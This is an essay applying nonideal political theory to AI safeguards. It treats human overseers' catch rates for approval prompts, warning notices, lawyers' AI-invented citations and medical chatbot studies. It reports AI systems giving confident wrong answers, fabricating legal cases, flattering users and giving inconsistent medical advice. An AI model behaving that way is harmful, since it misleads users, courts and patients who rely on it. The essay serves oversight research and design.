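# Nonideal theory for AI safety: designing for the users and overseers there are

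## Ideal and nonideal theory, and the user a safety design assumes

Political philosophers who do ideal theory work out what is right, assuming that people comply with what justice requires and that circumstances are favourable. Those who do nonideal theory work out what to do when people comply only partly and circumstances are poor. Designers of AI safeguards face a similar choice of assumptions, because many safeguards depend on a person doing a job well.

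A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs on its user's computer. Before it runs a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere, it may display the command and wait for the user's approval. This safeguard protects a user who reads the command, understands what it would do and refuses it if it is harmful, but the same safeguard does nothing for a user who has already approved thirty harmless commands that morning and approves the next one without reading it.

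The user in this example is an overseer, a person whose task is to check, approve, correct or stop an AI system. The overseer's catch rate is the share of wrong answers or dangerous actions that the checking stops. A designer who counts approval prompts as a safeguard has assumed some catch rate, often without writing it down. Few works explicitly connect nonideal theory with AI safety. Most work on such assumptions comes from philosophy, law, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

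### Compliance, realism and transition

The distinction goes back to *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the American philosopher John Rawls. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, sets out the two assumptions under which Rawls worked. The first is strict compliance, meaning that all relevant agents do what justice demands of them. The second is that natural and historical conditions are favourable, so that the society has enough wealth and development to realize justice. Rawls gave only a few pages to what happens when people act unjustly. He held that ideal theory has to come first because only it gives a systematic grasp of the more pressing problems of injustice.

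Rawls's principles of justice are for people with limited altruism and moderately scarce resources. But he assumed that people follow the rules once the rules are just.

Later philosophers used the word "ideal" for several things, and Valentini separates three contrasts that had run together:

- Full compliance against partial compliance. The question is what duties people have when others fail in theirs.
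- Utopian against realistic theory. Here philosophers disagree about whether facts about what is feasible should limit principles of justice at all, and if so which facts.
- End state against transition. Some philosophers try to describe the perfectly just society, while others look for improvements on the present one.

The contrast between full and partial compliance matters most for AI safety. A safeguard gives the overseer a duty, and the designer has to decide whether to rely on the overseer to perform it. This fits Rawls only loosely, because he had in mind duties of justice, and people who break those act unjustly. An overseer who misses a dangerous command may be tired or rushed, or may never have known enough to judge it. Compliance here has to mean doing what the design needs, whatever the cause of failure, so noncompliance includes some failures that Rawls would have attributed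 to circumstances. Valentini has an example that fits better than any of Rawls's. A theory of what a soldier ought to do on the battlefield must account for the limits on what soldiers can know and bear there, or it fails as an answer to that question.

Partial compliance also raises the question of who should make up the shortfall. Valentini takes three possible answers from the philosopher David Miller (do your fair share, do more, or do less) and gives a case for each. Sandra is rich, lives in an unjust society and sees that nobody else gives to the poor. She should probably give more than her share, because her extra money does good even if nobody else gives. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week and need not do more, because the movement needs more campaigners, not more hours from him. Jason knows that a large enough protest would save an activist from prison, but that nobody else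 will turn up. If he protests alone, he will achieve nothing and face hostility. Valentini tentatively concludes that people should do what is reasonably within their power, which varies with the case.

A company whose users do not check is in a similar position. It may resemble Sandra if it can add an automatic filter that works whether or not anyone reads. It may resemble Jason if nobody reads its warning and the warning only uses up attention, in which case it might do better to drop it. The company cannot tell which case applies until it knows how its users behave.

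Utopian and realistic theories differ in how much human weakness they assume. A theorist who assumes too little writes principles for a situation that nobody is in. Valentini uses the example of a tithe to show the danger of assuming too much. Suppose that justice requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income. A theorist who takes their selfishness as given might prescribe 1%, which they would be more likely to pay, but this would hide how far short they fall. Valentini follows the political theorist Joseph Carens in holding that a theorist should assume few facts when setting a standard for measuring failure, and many when looking for a prescription that works. A claim that a product is safe in use is a kind of prescription, so it should assume many facts. Critics object that this approach loses sight of the standard, and some philosophers would give up the terms "ideal" and "nonideal"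 altogether.

In the dispute over end states, the economist Amartya Sen argued that reformers can do without a picture of perfect justice, just as one can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. A. John Simmons replied that comparing the two peaks is enough only if both lie on feasible routes to the highest. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026) defines ideal theory in this sense as theorizing that aims to characterize ideal or perfect justice. This definition is separate from any assumption about how attentive people are, and the distinction matters for AI alignment.

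### Abstraction, idealization and the second best

Finding where a design assumes compliance requires a further distinction, between abstraction and idealization, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill drew in criticizing Rawls. Abstraction leaves out a feature of people, so the argument does not depend on whether they have it. Idealization ascribes to people a feature they lack, so the argument holds only for people who have it. Everyone who reasons in general terms abstracts. A rule about braking distances that does not mention eye colour still applies to every driver, but one that assumes drivers react instantly applies to none. O'Neill argued that Rawls had idealized while claiming to abstract, by giving the imagined people who choose principles of justice a degree of independence from one another that no human being has.

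Philosophers have disputed whether O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealization holds. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, defends it against two misreadings. Henry Shue took idealization to add something positive to an example and abstraction to delete something negative. Hope answers that a philosopher who imagines a world without slavery could equally be described as adding freedom or deleting domination, so Shue's version can't distinguish the two. Holly Lawford-Smith objected that any omission can be treated as a denial, because leaving a feature out asserts that it is absent. Hope rejects this because it contradicts O'Neill's remarks on omission.

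The objection deserves more careful consideration for safety documents, because they tend not to describe the overseer. "A human reviews each output," for example, mentions neither fatigue nor time pressure. This omission is a harmless abstraction if the system stays safe with tired reviewers as well as alert ones. If the system is safe only with alert reviewers, the omission is an idealization, because the writer has implicitly assumed that every reviewer is alert.

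One might still hope that a safeguard built for a perfect overseer would work almost as well with an imperfect one, and that every step towards the perfect arrangement would help. A theorem in economics gives a reason for doubt. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best in 1956. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) measure welfare as a function of the quantities of n goods, and let Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe what the economy can produce. At the optimum, for every good i,

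Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ

where the subscripts on F and Φ mark partial derivatives. In words, the rate at which people would trade one good for another equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that something nobody can remove, a monopoly perhaps, holds the first of these ratios at k times its proper value, with k different from 1. Maximizing F under this extra constraint gives new conditions for the remaining goods. These contain additional terms, which vanish only in special cases. So when one condition of the optimum fails, meeting all the others may no longer be best.

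The usual illustration is a polluting monopolist, whose high price keeps down output and therefore pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly and leaves the pollution untaxed, it fixes one fault but may make people worse off. The theorem means we cannot presume that partial repairs help, although it does not show that they always do harm.

Political philosophers applied the idea to justice. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, imagines a perfectly just society in which all citizens are honest and open with one another. Abolishing privacy protections today would make a real society more like that one in one respect, but given existing imbalances of power, it would probably create new injustices.

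The same reversal can happen with approval prompts. In an invented example, an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. One design asks the user to approve all 1,000. Another asks only about the 100 that an automatic filter marks as risky, and the filter misses 2 of the dangerous ones. For a user who reads everything and never errs, asking about everything is better, because no dangerous action gets through, compared with 2 under the filter. But a user may become less attentive as requests increase. Suppose that with 1,000 requests, the user catches only 2 of the 10 dangerous actions, and that with 100 requests, the same user catches 6 of the 8 that the filter marked. Then 8 dangerous actions get through without the filter and 4 get through with it, including the 2 that the filter missed, so the design that was better for the perfect user lets through twice as many dangerous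 actions for this one.

### How the distinction reached AI

Researchers on algorithmic fairness encountered the distinction first. They had proposed many fairness metrics, formulas that measure how far a system's decisions depart from some equality between groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires that men and women receive a favourable decision at the same rate. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe how researchers usually adopt a picture of a fair world, turn it into a metric, and adjust the algorithm until the measured gap closes. They call this small-scale ideal theory and argue that it has the same problems as the large-scale kind.

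One problem is that a metric measures only what its ideal includes. A judge who denies parole to every defendant treats all groups alike and so satisfies the metric, although many of those defendants have a just complaint. Another problem is that the size of a gap does not show how to close it. In earlier work that Fazelpour and Lipton cite, Lipton and other colleagues examined algorithms that may not look at gender but must still satisfy demographic parity. On admissions data from a computer science programme, such an algorithm used applicants' subfields as a proxy for gender. It achieved parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, but it penalized women who applied in the subfields with the fewest women. This is another example of the second best, from real data rather than a thought experiment.

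The remaining problem comes from assuming strict compliance. If schools discriminated against applicants before an employer saw them, a metric may reveal the disparity, but it doesn't settle what that employer owes to whom. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly interpret the well-known proofs that several fairness metrics cannot all hold at once. They take the proofs to show that a single decision-maker who controls only the algorithm's predictions cannot end every disparity alone, not that fairness is impossible, as some readers concluded. The designer of an approval prompt is in much the same position, since they control the prompt but not the person using it.

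They recommend instead studying the whole system over time, including the people who use the model's predictions to make decisions. They also adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that ideals should serve as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, open to revision when they fail in practice. Their paper is about method, and they measured no user's behaviour, but the recommendation applies to oversight with little change, since "a person will check it" is also a hypothesis about how to solve a problem. Their warning about labels applies too. They cite a hiring company, Pymetrics, that called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of one parity metric. A developer can similarly cite the presence of a human in the process as proof that a system is safe.

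Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, extended the charge from fairness to the whole field of AI ethics. Estrada follows the philosopher Charles Mills in using "ideal theory" to mean a habit of idealizing that excludes or marginalizes the actual world. Estrada attributes the habit partly to the field's mix of disciplines, since scholars with different training can easily agree that fairness is a virtue but find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires in a range of real cases. Estrada also argues that scholars depend on money from the industry they study, which makes abstract questions more comfortable than questions about police contracts or working conditions. Estrada doesn't survey the literature, so the diagnosis rests on an insider's impressions.

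Estrada's proposal to examine transparency, accountability and explainability next is still useful. An explanation protects people only if someone reads it and can act on it. Mills added that ideal theory appeals to those whose own lives come closest to the ideal, and this could happen with safeguards too. The engineer who designs an approval prompt can probably read the commands it displays, but many of its users cannot. They fail more from lack of knowledge than from lack of will. Philosophers have also applied the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory to the theory of knowledge, as McKenna and Dunne (2025) do in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*.

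Pattison applies the distinction to alignment and appears to reach the opposite verdict, that alignment practice is already nonideal and is better for it. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate higher. Raters compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on many such comparisons to predict the raters' preferences, and use its scores to adjust the first. No one has to say what a perfectly just AI would be like at any stage. Pattison adds that developers patch failures as they find them, write their policies mostly as prohibitions, and expect to revise their methods and rules. Even Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, began with principles that the company's researchers described as chosen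 ad hoc.

Pattison concludes that developers can improve models without a picture of perfect justice, which favours Sen over Simmons. The evidence is good for one kind of improvement, since models did become better at refusing to help with crimes and at avoiding hate speech. It is weaker as an answer to Simmons, who worried that a series of local improvements might end at a point where any further small change makes things worse, even though a better arrangement exists. Pattison also grants that models remain inconsistent on moral questions, for instance from one language to another, and leaves ideal theory a supporting role in long-term planning, positive duties and alignment across cultures.

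All of this concerns the contrast between an end state and the transition to it. Pattison says the article is about "the intentions of the theorist, not their use of assumptions", and leaves idealization to others. A method can therefore be nonideal in Pattison's sense and heavily idealized in O'Neill's. RLHF doesn't require a blueprint of justice, but it does require raters who can tell which of two answers is better. If they prefer a false answer stated confidently to a true one stated hesitantly, training will reinforce that preference. Whether developers began with a utopia doesn't settle whether people have the abilities that safeguards assume, but developers can measure those abilities.

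### A test for the hidden overseer

A safety claim that depends on a person can go through four steps. Name the person the safeguard relies on. State the catch rate the claim needs. Replace that figure with the rate that people in that position have achieved when someone measured it. Then see whether the claim survives. The arithmetic is short:

**harm that gets through = rate of dangerous events × (1 − catch rate)**

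The needed catch rate is seldom in the documents, but one can calculate it by rearranging the formula. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the harm the designer will tolerate to the rate of dangerous events. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command once in every 1,000 commands, and its maker claims that no more than one dangerous command will run in every 100,000. The maker then needs users who catch 99% of the dangerous commands. If measurement shows that users catch 90%, nine percentage points fewer, a dangerous command runs once in every 10,000 commands, ten times the rate the maker claimed. If they catch 60%, it happens once in every 2,500, or forty times the claimed rate. (These figures are again invented; what users of coding agents really catch has to be measured by experiment.) The safeguards that depend most on the overseer are therefore the most sensitive to a wrong estimate of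 how much that person catches.

Specifying the user a safety design assumes takes care. The user of a coding agent may be a professional programmer or someone who has never written a program, and the two may catch errors at very different rates. An average catch rate can also mislead if people catch nearly all the crude errors but hardly any of the subtle ones, and the subtle ones cause the damage.

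Two terms describe the most common way the measured catch rate falls below the needed one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Overreliance is the act of following an AI system when it is wrong, which an experimenter can count. When the overseer's job is to accept or reject an AI's answers, the rate of overreliance on wrong answers is 1 minus the catch rate. People can overrely without automation bias, as when a patient follows a mistaken diagnosis because they have no evidence to judge it by. The distinction affects the fix, because a biased overseer may need a reason to look again at evidence already on the screen, while an uninformed one must be given evidence or replaced.

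Catch rates also change after they are measured. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row, can lower them within an afternoon. Deskilling, the loss of skills people stop practicing because a machine does the work, can lower them over months or years. They can fall, too, if the model becomes more sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, because users welcome its errors more and so find them harder to spot. They could rise if research on scalable oversight finds methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. A catch rate therefore applies to particular people doing a particular task with a particular system, and a designer who borrows one from elsewhere is also assuming that it holds for their own case.

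The formula is a first approximation and can mislead. It counts all dangerous events as equally bad, so where one deleted database outweighs a hundred broken scripts, each kind of event should be calculated separately. It ignores false alarms, so an overseer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% even though the system is now useless. It also treats the two factors as independent, when they may not be. A user who meets one dangerous request in 10,000 has little reason to keep looking, so a safer model could come with a less watchful overseer. A user who trusts the prompt may also give an agent wider powers than before, in which case the safeguard raises the rate of dangerous events.

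A second overseer helps less than one would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. If two people each miss 40% of dangerous commands independently, together they miss 16%. But if both miss the same 40% because those commands are hard to read, the second person catches nothing that the first missed.

When a claim fails the test, the designer can try to raise the catch rate with training or a clearer display. The designer can also tighten the limits on what the system can do, which reduces the rate of dangerous events even when nobody is paying attention. Or the designer can leave the safeguard unchanged and publish the weaker claim that the measured rate supports.

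## Chatbot warnings that tell people to check the answer

Chatbots give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and the companies that run them usually add a notice. OpenAI's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google put "Check important info" on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in April 2025. By November it was testing a larger notice that read "Double-check important information", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). Microsoft's terms of use for its assistant Copilot went further, stating that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", although the company was selling it to businesses. A spokesperson called this "legacy language" and promised to change it, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026).

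A warning to check the answer relies on sceptical readers to catch the model's errors, since it doesn't make the model more accurate. The overseer is therefore anyone who uses the product. If a chatbot gets one question in 20 wrong and its maker wants users to end up with a wrong answer no more than once in 100 questions, readers have to catch at least 80% of the errors.

Companies may also hope that a notice limits their liability. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, consider this protection limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

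### How often people reject a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how people treat wrong answers in three experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. The 1,372 participants worked on seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

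Participants with access to a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) could consult it on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short, confident explanation. The screen showed everything participants needed to check the answer.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, so their catch rate was about 20%. At that rate, people using a chatbot that is wrong on one question in 20 would still follow a wrong answer on one in 25 of the questions they consult it on.

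The 80% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot.

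Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This is bad for any safeguard that depends on users doubting the answer, since people who feel sure have little reason to check.

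Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. In the pooled data, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were better at rejecting wrong answers. The evidence for these two traits is less consistent than for trust, because in the second experiment neither predicted whether people followed the chatbot. About a third of the participants in that experiment used the chatbot once or never, and they performed much like people without one.

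The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but hurried people were worse at finding the right answer themselves. People who rejected a wrong answer did not always find the right one. In the pooled data, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, compared with only 6.2% under time pressure.

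The third experiment, with 450 people, came closest to ideal conditions for checking answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Ordinary users seldom have such conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule, for example, doesn't immediately learn whether the answer was right. Shaw and Nave also combined the payment with the feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

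### When it makes sense to defer

People who catch few errors may still be better off with the chatbot than without it. Let p be the share of questions on which it is right. With the accuracies from the first experiment, rounded to 71%, 31% and 46%,

**accuracy with access = 0.71p + 0.31(1 − p)**

Accuracy with access is higher than the unaided 0.46 whenever p, the chatbot's chance of being right, is above 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. (The unrounded figures give 36.2%.) If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, accuracy with access is 67%, so out of 1,000 questions people get 330 wrong instead of 540. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot as they treated this one, but they would probably consult it more.

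The same numbers show that readers have less reason to check a better chatbot. Careful readers would benefit from correct help as before, but do as well with wrong help as with none. If the chatbot is right half the time, this would raise their accuracy from 51% to 58.5%. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise only from 67% to 68.5%, and they would still have to make the effort to check every answer. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they also grant that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. Even when deferring is sensible for the user, it can leave the chatbot's maker with no safeguard.

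But this average, like the formula for harm that gets through, treats all errors as equally bad. It also leaves out harm to anyone other than the user.

### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who files a brief containing a chatbot's errors passes them on to a client, an opponent and a court. In theory, lawyers are also among the overseers most likely to follow a warning to check the answer. They have a professional duty to check what they file, judges can punish them if they don't, and they can easily look up whether a case exists.

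In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings by the same lawyer, barred the lawyer from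 the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from this count, because lawyers don't report the invented citations they delete before filing. Charlotin's database also includes some AI-generated arguments, and it leaves out fake citations that no court decision discusses. The total is probably small compared with the amount of legal work that people now do with AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, and Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

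New cases have also declined. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If that is right, courts see fewer fakes because chatbots invent fewer, and lawyers may be no better at catching them than before.

The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they should have contested, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cited cases exist, so a lawyer who only looks up each citation will miss the problem.

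Training doesn't reliably make people read carefully either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained planted errors did significantly worse than those whose version had none.

### Better notices and other redesigns

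Shaw and Nave found a low catch rate but did not test whether a warning would raise it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read advice under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

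The trial is weaker evidence against notices than its title suggests. The students gave the AI's advice little weight even without a notice, so the notice had little left to reduce. The researchers had also written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to catch. The result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis with the notice runs from about half to more than two and a half times the odds without it.

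Other studies are not much more encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels on a flattering chatbot changed how people saw it, but did not significantly change how much it convinced them that they were in the right. A notice could even increase trust, though the evidence for this is a single remark. One respondent in Todkar's exploratory survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), gained confidence because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on several kinds of intervention and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Notices that describe where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, since they helped people find errors in three areas.

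The best result for a general notice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which compared such a notice with two more elaborate designs. The 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with the words to which the model had assigned a low probability highlighted in red. The fourth saw an argument that implied an answer but left participants to work it out.

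The table gives the results for the logic questions. It covers only the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Switched to the advice when it was right | Kept own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

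The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and it did so for the logic questions but not the jars. People saw it just a few times, in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may fade as users learn to ignore it. Users who see a notice under every answer for a year have far more opportunity to do so.

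Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. In the table, highlighting led 18 more people out of every 100 to reject wrong advice and 14 more out of every 100 to reject right advice. It therefore leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is wrong in more than 44% of its disagreements with the user. For implied answers, the threshold is about 30%. These thresholds are rough because the increases in rejected right advice were not statistically significant. They also assume that both mistakes are equally bad, but a hospital might accept its staff ignoring several good suggestions if that kept them from following one harmful one.

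The highlighting may have failed partly because readers can't tell a model's uncertainty about wording, such as which of two synonyms to use, from its uncertainty about facts. Earlier research had found that highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information, so the effect may depend on the task. Stating uncertainty in ordinary language may work better. In one experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users felt and how accurate the model was.

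Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Designers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions because they force the user to think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of them on people making nutrition decisions with an AI's suggestions, and Bo and colleagues list such steps among the methods that earlier research found effective. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' own experiment committed first, so it has no comparison group for this step. Participants rejected 44% of the wrong advice when it came without additions, twice the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. But the two experiments used different questions, and Bo and colleagues excluded everyone whose first answer already matched the advice, which removed the people who would have made the same mistake unaided. The medical students had also committed to a diagnosis first,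 which may be one reason so few of them changed it.

Linked sources make an answer easier to check. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources or contain visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to test.

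A cited source helps only readers who open it, and it may not support the claim it is cited for. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Users tend to dislike the extra effort. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated all three redesigned versions less helpful than the plain advice. Those who saw the highlighting also found the advice less accurate and felt less confident. Implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study where people choosing cars found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions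 with it. A company that picks its design by user ratings would probably choose the plain version.

Some checks don't need a sceptical reader. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. A company could run such a check before its chatbot displayed an answer, to catch invented cases that a hurried lawyer would miss. The software can't check whether a real case supports the point it is cited for, so, as Hicks notes, someone still has to read the case.

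## Medical advice: a safe model tested without its users

Developers test medical chatbots before releasing them because people who cannot check an answer need it to be right. In the usual test, an evaluator gives the model a complete description of a patient's case, asks a clear question and scores the reply. A good score is evidence of safety only if users also report every relevant fact and pick the right advice out of the answer.

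Many people now depend on that assumption. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice chatbots give to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among people who get health information from AI, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models alone with models used by ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to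 work out what to mention.

The 1,298 participants all lived in the UK. Each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

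When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did significantly better than these participants, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

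The models were therefore not very safe to begin with. Even users who communicated with them perfectly would have received the wrong course of action in more than four cases out of ten. The 94.9% may also overstate the models' accuracy, because a list of conditions counted as correct if any one of them matched the doctors' list. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since people in both groups answered the same questions in the same way.

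### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned, which shows how much was lost at each stage.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
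| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than they identified one when tested without users. Participants named a relevant condition in their answers less often still, by at least 34 percentage points.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Only seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. In one transcript, a participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

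The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model focused on a single term in the message that had little to do with the case (in one case, "Saudi Arabia"). A model also twice began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number as well as the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming pair of conversations, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model, but the other participant's omission may have contributed,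 though a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

Participants often failed to choose the right condition even when it came up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers too readily, but here people also passed over right ones. Some did manage the model well, including one participant with a kidney stone scenario who steered the conversation back after the model misread the symptoms.

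Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is. But the larger counts show that information was lost in both directions, so giving the model more medical knowledge would not have been enough to fix the problem.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right. Scores on the exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists the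 possible answers, so a model can pass without having to find out a person's symptoms or make its advice clear to a layperson.

Simulated patients did much better than people, even though testing with them seems closer to real use. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

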